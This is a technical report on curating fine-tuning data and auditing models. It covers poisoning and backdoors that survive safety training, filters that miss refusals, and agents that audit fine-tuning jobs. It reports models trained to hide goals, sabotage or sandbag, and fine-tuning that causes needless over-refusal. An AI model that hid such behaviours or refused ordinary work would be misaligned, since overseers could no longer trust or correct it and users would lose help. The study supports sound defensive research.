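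Training on clean data afterwards can undo some of the harm. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on enough clean samples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 samples that imitated safety training cut the success rate to below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model poisoned during pretraining, similar training removed almost all of the backdoor's effect, while ordinary pretraining on clean data reduced it only slowly.

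Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full safety training of a real assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues have since found, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), that a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data can survive supervised, preference and reinforcement training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters. A reviewer who read all the data from those later stages would have found no poisoned samples.

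### Safety sets small enough to read

A useful safety dataset can be small enough for one person to read in full. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 general instructions mixed with between 100 and 2,000 safety samples. Responses became less harmful with only 100 safety samples, and 500 to 1,000 made a substantial difference. Scores on general tests hardly changed. At one minute per sample, one person can read 300 samples in a five-hour day and 1,000 in about 17 hours.

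GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the responses in that dataset. Bianchi and colleagues report a manual review of them, but their appendix mentions checking only "several examples", so it is unclear how many they read. Reading all 2,000 would still not have shown two problems that came out when they tested the trained models:

- With 2,000 safety samples, the model needlessly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts.
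- Safety samples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") reduced harmful answers less than samples phrased as instructions.

Souly and colleagues also saw over-refusal increase in Llama. Of 100 harmless questions that sound risky, it refused 6% before fine-tuning and 29% after fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned samples.

Bianchi and colleagues used old, small models and tested them with direct requests that didn't try to trick them, so a few hundred samples may be too few for a current assistant. Recent open releases use more, though the amounts differ widely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) lists about 4,000 safety samples alongside hundreds of thousands for following instructions. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, used 28,437 preference pairs, of which 8,275 belong to subsets marked harmful. In *Olmo 3* (2025), about 4% of the fine-tuning prompts for the 7-billion-parameter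 reasoning model, or 89,642, came from three safety datasets.

| Release | Data | Items | Hours at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Safety samples | about 4,000 | 67 |
| *Olmo 3* | Preference prompts from safety datasets | 11,881 | 198 |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | All preference pairs | 28,437 | 474 |
| *Olmo 3* | Fine-tuning prompts from safety datasets | 89,642 | 1,494 |
| *Olmo 3* | All fine-tuning prompts | 2,268,468 | 37,808 |

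The actual review time would be higher for preference pairs, which have two responses to read, and for Olmo 3, whose responses include written-out reasoning. Reading some of the Olmo 3 pairs would also be useful. For each prompt, the developers took the preferred response from a larger model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, so the label records which model wrote the text. The larger model will often respond better to a safety prompt, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

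Reviewers can have less to read when refusals repeat. In WildJailbreak, 82,728 adversarial prompts reuse the refusal written for a plainer version of the same request, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment*. The safety data in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) take every refusal from a list of 20 fixed sentences, so a reviewer can approve the list in a few minutes and then read only the prompts.

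Developers often rely on models instead of people to label or filter training data. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items, part of the WildGuardMix collection from which Olmo 3 took prompts. According to *Trust The Typical* (2026), GPT-4 labelled that training set, while people labelled the smaller test set. The 4,000 samples in Nemotron-Cascade 2 came from *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), whose developers used a safety classifier to filter responses. At a minute each, one person could read those 4,000 samples in less than two weeks of full-time work.

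So the claim fails for a separate, closed safety set of a few thousand samples. A set is closed if nobody adds samples after the review and no other part of the training data teaches the model when to refuse. The second condition is hard to meet. Bianchi and colleagues point out that models trained on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, pick up some of ChatGPT's refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a phrase filter to remove refusals from a general instruction mix, leaving about 300,000 samples, to keep the model from learning contradictory rules.

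Poisoned samples can also be outside the data that the curator labels as safety data. To settle whether Olmo 3's data contains any, reviewers would therefore have to read all 2.27 million prompts and their responses, not just the 89,642 from safety datasets. At a minute each, this would take one person about 19 years of full-time work, so the claim holds for the full dataset.

### Choosing what to read

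A curator who can't read every sample can start with those most likely to be bad instead of choosing at random. Suppose a set of 100,000 samples contains 250 bad ones, and 200 of those are among 5,000 samples from a new contractor. Reading the contractor's samples takes 83 hours and lets the curator remove as many bad samples as reading 80% of the whole set at random. If the bad samples are instead spread evenly through the set, the curator removes only 12 or 13 in the same 83 hours.

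Some of the reading should therefore stay random. In the first case, reviewers who read 1,200 random samples from the other 95,000 have a 47% chance of encountering at least one of the 50 bad samples there. Random selection also means that no contractor can count on a batch going unread.

A phrase filter like the one in *WildTeaming at Scale* can help select samples for human review. It finds refusals scattered through a general dataset, and a curator can have reviewers decide which are right instead of deleting them all. The filter misses samples that wrongly comply, since these contain no refusal phrase.

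A language model can also read every sample and pass the doubtful ones to people. If it flags 80% of the bad samples and 2% of the good ones, it will flag 200 bad and 1,995 good samples in the set of 100,000. People can read all 2,195 in 37 hours. Removing 200 bad samples by reading at random would take about 36 times as long.

The saving depends on the assumed detection rate, and the 50 samples that the model missed are now harder to find. They are among 97,805 unflagged samples, and a reviewer would have to read about 5,900 of these at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers who read only the flagged samples never see the ones the model missed, and the *CourtGuard* audit had the same limit.

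In another method, reviewers first verify a small set of examples, and a program then compares the rest of the data with them. *SAGE* (2026) does this for images. Its classifier, which sorted images into 100 classes, was most accurate with 200 verified examples, at 73.5%. Accuracy was 51.7% with 22 examples, which left most classes with none, and 68.7% with 500. These figures measure how well the classifier recognised what clean images showed, not how many poisoned images it detected, and refusals may not divide into classes as neatly as images do. If the pattern holds for refusals, a curator with time to verify 200 of them should spread them over many topics and include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

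## Automated filters that judge one sample at a time

At a minute per sample, one person would need 42 working weeks to read 100,000 samples. A fast automated filter can score them in a few hours. It turns each training example x into a number, s(x), and applies one rule:

reject x if s(x) ≥ t

The curator chooses the threshold t. Lowering it catches more bad samples but also rejects more good ones. If a set of N samples contains B bad ones, a filter with detection rate d and false positive rate f leaves B · (1 − d) bad samples in place and discards f · (N − B) good ones. For a set of 100,000:

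| Bad samples | Detection rate | False positive rate | Bad samples left | Good samples discarded | Share of rejected samples that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 90% | 1% | 25 | about 1,000 | 18% |
| 250 | 20% | 1% | 200 | about 1,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 1% | 500 | 950 | 83% |

A filter that detects 20% of the bad samples discards as many good samples as one that detects 90%, but it leaves 200 bad samples instead of 25. Even 25 may be too many, since 20 poisoned samples were sometimes enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

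A filter that reacts to dangerous subjects will tend to reject good refusals of dangerous requests, so it can remove a larger share of the safety samples than of the good data overall. If the set includes 5,000 safety samples and 800 of the 1,000 false positives fall among them, the curator loses 1% of the good data but 16% of the safety samples.

### What the filters measure

A moderation classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise harmful text. Its score is the estimated probability that a sample is unsafe. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested three such classifiers in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. OpenAI's Moderation API scores text in 11 categories of harm, and Llama Guard 3 gives a probability for the word "unsafe". WildGuard gives separate verdicts on whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether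 the response refuses.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads a written policy and a sample, then returns a verdict. The curator can change the policy without training a new classifier. But even a capable judge may fail to predict how the data will change a model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (*Alignment Forecasting*, 2026) gave frontier models 100 training examples and a description of the model to be trained on them, then asked for the probability that a fault such as deception would increase. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a case in which the fault increased gets a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

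Outlier statistics measure how unusual a sample is. The commonest for text is perplexity, which Liu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Robustifying Safety-Aligned Large Language Models through Clean Data Curation*, define as

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₀ … xᵢ₋₁) )

If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 0.05, the perplexity is 20.

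Some filters use the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it reads a sample. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, call their version LARF. It first finds the layer that affects refusals most, by scaling each layer's parameters up and down by 10% or 20% and counting how the number of refusals changes. In Llama-3-8B this was the 13th layer. LARF then averages that layer's representations over a set of refusals and over a set of harmful answers to the same requests, and scores each new sample by

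score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the refusal average

A persona vector works on the same principle but represents a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in 2025. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations (the numbers inside it) on text that shows the trait and on text that doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its use for screening training data, which relies on the projection difference:

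score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here v is the persona vector, y is the training response, y′ is the response the model would give, and a stands for the activations. Suppose the training response measures 2.9 along the vector. If the model's own response measures 0.4, the score is 2.5, and training would push the model toward the trait. If the model's own response already measures 2.8, the score is only 0.1, and training on the sample would change the model little.

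Data attribution estimates a sample's effect on the trained model. The classical formula is the influence function,

influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

where φ measures the behaviour of interest, ℓ(z) is the loss on sample z, and ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space along which a quantity rises fastest. H describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. For all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model it would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it or leave it out.

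Pan and colleagues collect a few known bad examples and measure the cosine between their combined gradient and the gradient of each training sample. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the bad examples' combined gradient is (3, 4). A sample with the gradient (4, 3) has a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, so training on it would also make the bad examples more likely. A sample with the gradient (4, −3) has a cosine of 0.

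### When the harm belongs to the set

All these scores describe one example at a time, but the harm can come from what a model learns from many examples together. A curator can't remove that kind of harm by choosing a better threshold.

Wrong refusals are the clearest example of what these filters miss. "I'm sorry, I can't discuss dangerous chemicals" contains no harmful text, so a harmful-text classifier will pass it even as the response to a harmless question about cleaning products. Perplexity is no more useful here. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B assigned lower perplexity to safe responses to risky requests than to ordinary text or harmful responses. The opening of a refusal would be less predictable after a harmless request, but its stock wording would probably still keep the average perplexity low.

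A curator can combine WildGuard's verdicts to flag every refusal of a prompt it judges harmless. This catches obvious mistakes, but when a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one, WildGuard is likely to make the same mistake as the person who wrote the refusal. The rule also can't detect unequal treatment, which shows up only when many samples are compared.

Samples with harmless prompts and helpful responses can also weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported this in 2023, using ordinary instruction data such as the public Alpaca set. He, Xia and Henderson looked for the samples responsible in 2024 by comparing gradients. LARF made the effect easier to measure. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 samples from Alpaca or from Dolly, another general instruction set, and then sent it harmful requests from a test called HarmBench. The table gives the share that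 it answered harmfully:

| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 random samples | 18.5% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 samples with the highest LARF scores | 39.0% | 85.0% |

The 1,000 Alpaca samples with the *lowest* scores brought the rate down to 0%. So individual samples differ in how much damage they do, and a score that depends on the model can rank them even when nothing in their text looks harmful. But the random samples also did a lot of damage, particularly those from Dolly, so the high-scoring samples were not the only cause.

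Removing the highest-scoring samples therefore helps only a little. Li and colleagues took 10,000 samples each of programming, medical and mathematical data, removed the 2,000 with the highest scores, and fine-tuned three models on the rest. Compared with removing 2,000 at random, this lowered the rate of the most harmful answers by 0 to 6 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and dataset, with an average of 2.7. Task performance hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

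Samples in a harmful set can also duplicate one another's effect. Suppose a model learns a bad behavior once it has been trained on 50 samples with the same flaw, and the set contains 250. Deleting up to 200 of them would change nothing, so an exact measurement of each sample's own effect would be zero for all 250.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found something close to this. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects as well, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. A judge model rated 45% of its answers to 44 test questions as misaligned. If every example had contributed an equal and separate share, deleting 20% of them would have cut this to 36%. The team trained 12 models for each kind of deletion:

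| Deleted 20% | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | almost unchanged |
| Those WildGuard scored as most harmful | no significant change |
| Those with the most influence, by data attribution | about 40% |
| Those with the least influence, by data attribution | almost 55% |

Deleting even the best-chosen 1,180 examples removed only 5 of the 45 points. In another experiment, training on just 5% of the examples, about 295 chosen at random, made the model slightly *more* misaligned than training on the full set. Those 295 examples weren't mixed with good data, so the result doesn't show that 295 bad samples would do as much damage in a set of 100,000.

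The WildGuard classifier labelled all the bad examples as unsafe, so a curator who used it in the ordinary way would have rejected the whole dataset. It did poorly at choosing which fifth of this uniformly bad set to delete. When Paulo and colleagues mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard told them apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for attribution. They report that attribution was still at least as good at choosing what to delete, but a curator able to delete half of the mixed set could use WildGuard to remove nearly all the bad advice.

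### How well the newer filters work

Pan and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary curation. Among 41,573 ordinary samples, they hid either 97 harmful ones from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, or about 65 from XSTest-Response. They also added more than 120 good refusals of unsafe requests, so a filter couldn't succeed by rejecting every sample on a dangerous subject. For each filter, they then deleted the 100 top-ranked samples and retrained Llama-3-8B on the rest.

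| Filter | ToxicChat: bad samples found | ToxicChat: harmful answers after retraining | XSTest-Response: bad samples found | XSTest-Response: harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3% | – | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 16.5% | 96.7% | 28.8% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.0% | 90.0% | 86.4% | 50% |
| WildGuard | 47.4% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 15% |
| Data attribution | 52.6% | 86.7% | 86.4% | 5% |

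On ToxicChat, every filter missed nearly half of the bad samples or more, and retraining barely helped. The test had only 30 prompts, so the difference between 90.0% and 86.7% is one answer. On XSTest-Response, Llama Guard and attribution found the same share of the bad samples, but the model retrained after Llama Guard filtering gave harmful answers to 10 of the 20 test prompts, while the one retrained after attribution did so for 1. Some bad samples may matter more than others, though one small test can't establish this.

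Attribution can depend on other checks, as it did when Pan and colleagues used Llama Guard to pick out fewer than 200 candidates for their known bad examples and people then removed the harmless ones. But a curator can also give it examples of a fault for which no classifier exists. The same team added 150 gender-biased samples to 10,000 biographies labelled with occupations. Attribution's 100 top-ranked samples included 61 of the 150 using Llama-3-8B and 67 using Gemma-2-9B, compared with 50 for a filter based on general text similarity. Deleting the 100 top-ranked samples reduced the gender gap in Llama's predictions only from 0.16 to 0.14, but reduced Gemma's from 0.08 to 0.02. A curator might look for uneven refusals in the same way, starting from a few confirmed examples.

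In production data, no one knows in advance which samples are bad. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a tendency to comply with harmful requests back to contaminated preference pairs in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. Deleting the flagged pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, and switching their labels reduced it by 78%. Removing everything that came from the problematic source models reduced it by 85%, so at least for this fault, filtering by source worked better than scoring pairs individually.

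Persona vectors have had an independent test. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, used four datasets in which half the samples were bad, and tried to remove the ones that made a model more "evil" or more sycophantic. The projection difference competed well with influence functions when the bad samples resembled the test questions, as bad medical advice did. It became less reliable on a set of mathematical mistakes, where a simpler version that omits the model's own response sometimes failed entirely. Substituting the persona vector for φ in the influence formula gave the best results across the datasets, but took far longer:

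| Method | Time for 1,000 samples | Time for 100,000 at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector without the model's own response | 57 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 32 hours |

These times exclude approximating H, which only the influence function needs. Kowal and colleagues also tried the fastest method on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. A model fine-tuned on the safest 5% scored 0.8 and followed instructions as well as the model trained on the full set. The 1.5-point difference is small, and a model can score low on this trait while refusing too much or too little. Screening for over-refusal would need a vector for that behaviour.

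Attribution scores also depend on the model that produced them. Paulo and colleagues found that scores from one model helped filter data for another, but not as much as the second model's own scores did. A curator who sells or publishes a dataset therefore can't rely on a single ranking of its samples for every model that might be trained on it.

Filters can select good safety samples as well as reject bad ones. In *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a trained selector ranked safety samples by how well they helped a model resist later harmful fine-tuning. The selected samples lowered the harmful score by an average of 3.54 points compared with a random selection, but by only 0.5 points compared with the full set. The main gain over the full set was that training was 2.46 times as fast.

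Someone still has to decide what to do with the samples a filter flags. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applied attribution to 200 fine-tuning pairs in a test of refusals. Two raters reviewed the flagged pairs and agreed with a kappa of 0.57, well below the 0.84 for Khorramrouz and Levy's raters, who judged whether a response declines.

### Screening by fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning provider can screen a customer's file before training starts. According to Pan and colleagues, Qi and colleagues judged in 2023 that services were poor at detecting unsafe uploads. More recently, Chen and colleagues mixed harmless samples with samples that cause misalignment, and used a language-model classifier to find the harmful ones. When they added signals from an automated reading of the data, the classifier found problematic samples that both OpenAI's fine-tuning filter and the classifier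 alone had missed.

The team built its faulty datasets from samples that pass a safety monitor, so its results concern hard cases, and OpenAI's filter may do much better on crude uploads. Better detection also didn't clearly produce a better model. When the team removed flagged samples from UltraChat, a real conversation dataset, the resulting models usually chose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests, but an auditing agent that held open-ended conversations with them found little advantage.

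Refusals are also hard for providers to judge because the right answer depends on the customer's policy. A shop may want its assistant to decline every medical question, but training on those refusals would make a clinic's assistant useless. A provider that doesn't know the intended use can't tell whether the refusals reflect a strict policy or a mistake.

### What filters still catch

There is good evidence that determined adversaries may bypass automated filters. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) reports a poisoning effect that survived eleven data-level defences and depended on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned samples.

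Careless contractors and vandals who paste in openly harmful answers don't test their samples against a filter before submitting them. For openly harmful text, WildGuard's result on XSTest-Response is encouraging. It caught 89.4% of the bad samples and wrongly flagged 41 of about 41,700 good ones, a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, a curator with 250 such bad samples in a set of 100,000 would be left with about 27 of them and would lose about 100 good samples. This may be optimistic, since Pan and colleagues note that the test resembles such classifiers' training data. WildGuard caught 47.4% of the bad samples in ToxicChat, and at that rate about 130 of the curator's 250 would remain.

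Ordinary mistakes are also common enough for a filter's warnings to be useful. With 5,000 bad samples in 100,000, 83% of the rejected samples in the first table were bad, so reviewers would waste little time on false alarms. The 500 bad samples that the filter missed would make up 0.5% of the remaining data. They could still do harm if they all trained the model to make the same mistake, but scattered mistakes are less likely to reinforce one another than samples designed to work together.

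When contributors are careless, a filter is good at finding answers that openly comply with harmful requests and can find blatant refusals of harmless ones, provided it examines the prompt and response together. It is poor at judging borderline refusals. In federated learning, even obvious mistakes are harder to catch because the filter has to run on the client's own device.

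## Auditing the dataset and the trained model together

After fine-tuning a model for a customer, a provider has the uploaded dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. An auditor with access to all three can look for a suspicious pattern in the data, then test whether the fine-tuned model has learned it, using the original model as a control.

Suppose a pharmacy uploads a dataset in which many of the refusals answer questions from older people. The auditor suspects that the new model will decline routine questions from anyone who mentions being old. To find out, the auditor runs a matched comparison on both models, using 100 harmless questions with and without a mention that the user is 80. In this invented example, the results are:

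| Model | Refusals, age not mentioned | Refusals, age mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Fine-tuned | 6 of 100 | 41 of 100 |

Mentioning age adds 35 refusals in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the original, so the part due to fine-tuning is

(41 − 6) − (3 − 2) = 34 refusals per 100 questions

An auditor with only the dataset could not tell whether the model had learned the pattern. With only the fine-tuned model, the auditor would have had little reason to try prompts that mention age, and could not have ruled out that the original model already treated older users this way. The test also works when no single refusal is clearly wrong, which is where per-sample filters fail.

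### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, automated this kind of investigation. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, a fine-tuning job to examine and let it use these tools in any order:

- reading individual samples from the dataset
- getting a summary of the whole dataset, for which a smaller model goes through it in chunks and copies out anything suspicious
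- sending the same prompt to the original and the fine-tuned model
- running a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests on either model
- running a tailored version of that benchmark, with the requests adapted to a pattern found in the data
- writing and running code.

The agent ended each audit by assigning a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would choose a threshold and flag every job that scored at or above it.

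The test set had 13 jobs, all run on GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Five were benign: two general-purpose datasets, a set of questions about proteins and disease, a set in Kashmiri, and a collection of insecure code written for teaching. The eight adversarial jobs covered six broad types, namely jailbreaks tied to a particular prompt, encoded text, a little bad data in a mostly good set, emergent misalignment, a backdoor, and traits that a misaligned model passes on through harmless-looking data. The team audited each job 20 times with each toolset, which gave 160 audits of adversarial jobs and 100 of benign jobs per toolset.

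OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the adversarial datasets. In the dataset where 1% of the samples were bad, it flagged only samples from the other 99%.

The table gives the share of adversarial audits that the agent flagged when the threshold allowed no false positives, 1% or 5%.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
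| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Reading samples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Samples and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Samples, queries, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Samples, queries, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Samples, queries, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Samples, queries, tailored benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
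| All of these and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

With every tool and a threshold of 9, the agent flagged 56.2% of the adversarial audits at a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged 23.1% when it could only read samples, and almost none when it could query the models but not see the data.

The two benchmark rows are the best evidence for auditing the data and the model together. When the agent could read samples but had to use the standard benchmark, it detected 1.9% of the adversarial models, with no false positives. When it could adapt the benchmark to those samples, it detected 45.3%. Many of the adversarial models gave fairly safe answers to the standard questions, so the agent needed the data to know what to ask. The summary also helped, because an agent that reads only a few samples out of a thousand will usually miss the 1% that are bad.

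Access to the models did not help automatically. Adding queries to the samples lowered detection slightly, from 23.1% to 20.3%.

At a 1% false positive rate, the agent flagged every adversarial job in at least some of its 20 audits. It did worst on the job that passed on traits through harmless-looking data. When it flagged that job, it often suspected a jailbreak because of the wording of the prompts, so some of these detections were partly luck.

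### How much the 1% figure can bear

The 1% false positive rate comes from one false positive in 100 audits of benign jobs. If the audits were independent, this result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 100 audits cover only five jobs, each audited 20 times. Repeating an audit shows how consistently the agent treats that job, but gives little evidence about how it would treat other jobs.

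That single audit also has a large effect on the detection rate. If the provider raises the threshold enough to avoid this false positive, detection with all the tools drops from 56.2% to 6.2%. If the audit had received a lower score, Egler and colleagues could have reported a 56.2% detection rate with no false positives.

The two sets of tools in the last two rows have identical AUROC and nearly equal detection rates at 5% false positives. The gap at 1% false positives, 4.2% without running code and 56.2% with it, probably comes from how a few benign audits happened to score, so it should not be attributed to running code.

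AUROC, which takes every threshold into account, was lower with all the tools (0.811) than with samples alone (0.849). The extra tools raised the scores of adversarial jobs, but also those of some benign jobs. The agent sometimes had some reason to suspect a benign job. For example, the model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. In other cases the agent was probably wrong, such as when it gave the protein dataset high scores because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

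"Benign" here describes the customer's purpose, not the effect on the model. Alpaca is one of the five benign datasets, although Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on it can weaken a model's refusals. A warning about Alpaca should therefore count as a false positive if the provider wants to catch malicious customers, but it may be correct if the provider wants to know whether a model has become less safe.

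A capable agent can also keep adapting its prompts until a benign model gives a harmful answer. Egler and colleagues list this as a limitation of their set-up. Sending the adapted prompts to the original model helps, but almost any fine-tuning may weaken refusals a little, so a stricter control would be a second model fine-tuned on a similar amount of ordinary data.

Pooling several audits made the scores more reliable. Ten agents audited the job separately, then an eleventh, with access to their full records, read their conclusions and investigated further before giving the final score. With only samples and queries, the pooled audit detected 49.4% with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Zero false positives in 100 audits would still be compatible with a true false positive rate of almost 3%.

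A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Eleven such audits would add roughly 9% to the cost of a job. An audit with the full set of tools costs more.

Detection also depends on the choice of auditor. With samples and queries, OpenAI's o3 had a detection rate of 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 4's. Both models are well behind current ones, so a newer auditor might do better. Egler and colleagues warn that attackers can still often evade detection at these rates.

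### One bad job in a thousand

In the test, 8 of the 13 jobs were adversarial. A real service would presumably see a far smaller share. Suppose it receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are bad, and audits each one with a detection rate of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%:

- 0.562 × 100 ≈ 56 bad jobs flagged
- 100 − 56 = 44 bad jobs missed
- 0.01 × 99,900 ≈ 999 good jobs flagged

Only 56 of the 1,055 flagged jobs, about 5%, are bad. A provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each bad job it stopped.

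The audit is more useful for choosing which jobs people should investigate. Bad jobs make up 0.1% of all jobs but 5.3% of the flagged ones, so an investigator who checks flagged jobs finds bad ones about 53 times as often as one who picks at random. If each investigation takes an hour, checking all 1,055 flagged jobs would take one person about 26 weeks. A large provider could afford that, but the 44 bad jobs the audit missed would still go through.

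The provider could instead audit every job twice and flag only those that fail both times. If the errors were independent, this would flag about 32 bad jobs and 10 good ones, because 0.562² is 0.316 and 0.01² is 0.0001. But an agent that mistakes protein data for false medical information will probably do it again, so there would be more than 10 false alarms. Using a different model for the second audit might help, as long as the two models don't make the same mistakes.

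For half the flagged jobs to be bad, either bad jobs would have to make up about 1.7% of the total or the false positive rate would have to fall. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about 100 false alarms alongside the 56 bad jobs. Five benign jobs are far too few to show that an auditor is this accurate. By the same formula as for random reading, a provider would need to test about 3,000 different benign jobs with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

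### When the auditor has no training data

Outside auditors and companies that download open models often get a finished model without its training data. Several experiments have measured how much an audit can find without the data.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, in which teams investigated a model without knowing what its developers had trained it to do. The developers had taught the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and a goal of exploiting those supposed preferences, then trained it to conceal them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the goal. An investigator agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later succeeded at the same challenge using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. Another game, run by Taylor and colleagues, included two models that deliberately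 underperformed on certain tasks and three that did not. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Both games used very few models. AuditBench has 56, covering 14 hidden behaviours with four versions of each. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent access to each model but not to its training data, and let it make ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation.

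The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings and had the audited model continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A similar tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation. One hidden behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the model with this behaviour wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. These messages resembled its training data closely enough for the agent to guess the behaviour. An auditor without the dataset can therefore sometimes get the model to reproduce part of it.

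How well this worked depended on how the models were trained. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. On models trained with conversations demonstrating the behaviour and the stronger concealment training, the tools averaged 22.2%, and none beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Refusal samples are also demonstrations, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to deliberately hidden faults in safety data.

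Faults that nobody has tried to hide should be easier to find. In one AuditBench behaviour, which is close to over-refusal, the model withholds information when a user might harm animals. Even though all the models had received concealment training, the agent identified this behaviour through ordinary conversation in 60 of 64 runs. An auditor can detect over-refusal by asking the right harmless questions.

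Extra tools could also make the agent less effective here. The agent found the animal behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs when it had summaries of another auditing program's conversations with the model. It relied too much on the summaries and asked fewer questions of its own.

The 58.0% from AuditBench isn't directly comparable with the 56.2% from Egler and colleagues, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. The benchmark therefore can't measure false positives, and an agent isn't penalised for always reporting a problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller exercise that did include benign models. It reported that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had no training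 in concealment, and two benign models are too few to give a reliable false positive rate.

### Comparing the model before and after training

An auditor without the data may still have the original model. Subtracting one model from the other can then suggest what the data contained.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, they compute

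Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's logit for v − original model's logit for v

The texts can be ordinary web pages unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how many lists each token appears on. The recommended settings of 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each produce 30,000 lists. If "chocolate" appears on thousands of them, in texts that have nothing to do with food, the fine-tuning data probably involved chocolate.

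Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open copy of the model from the auditing game. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs. One of these tokens was "chocolate", which matched the false belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. The results also depended on the choice of text. Spanish text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish responses that English web text had not revealed.

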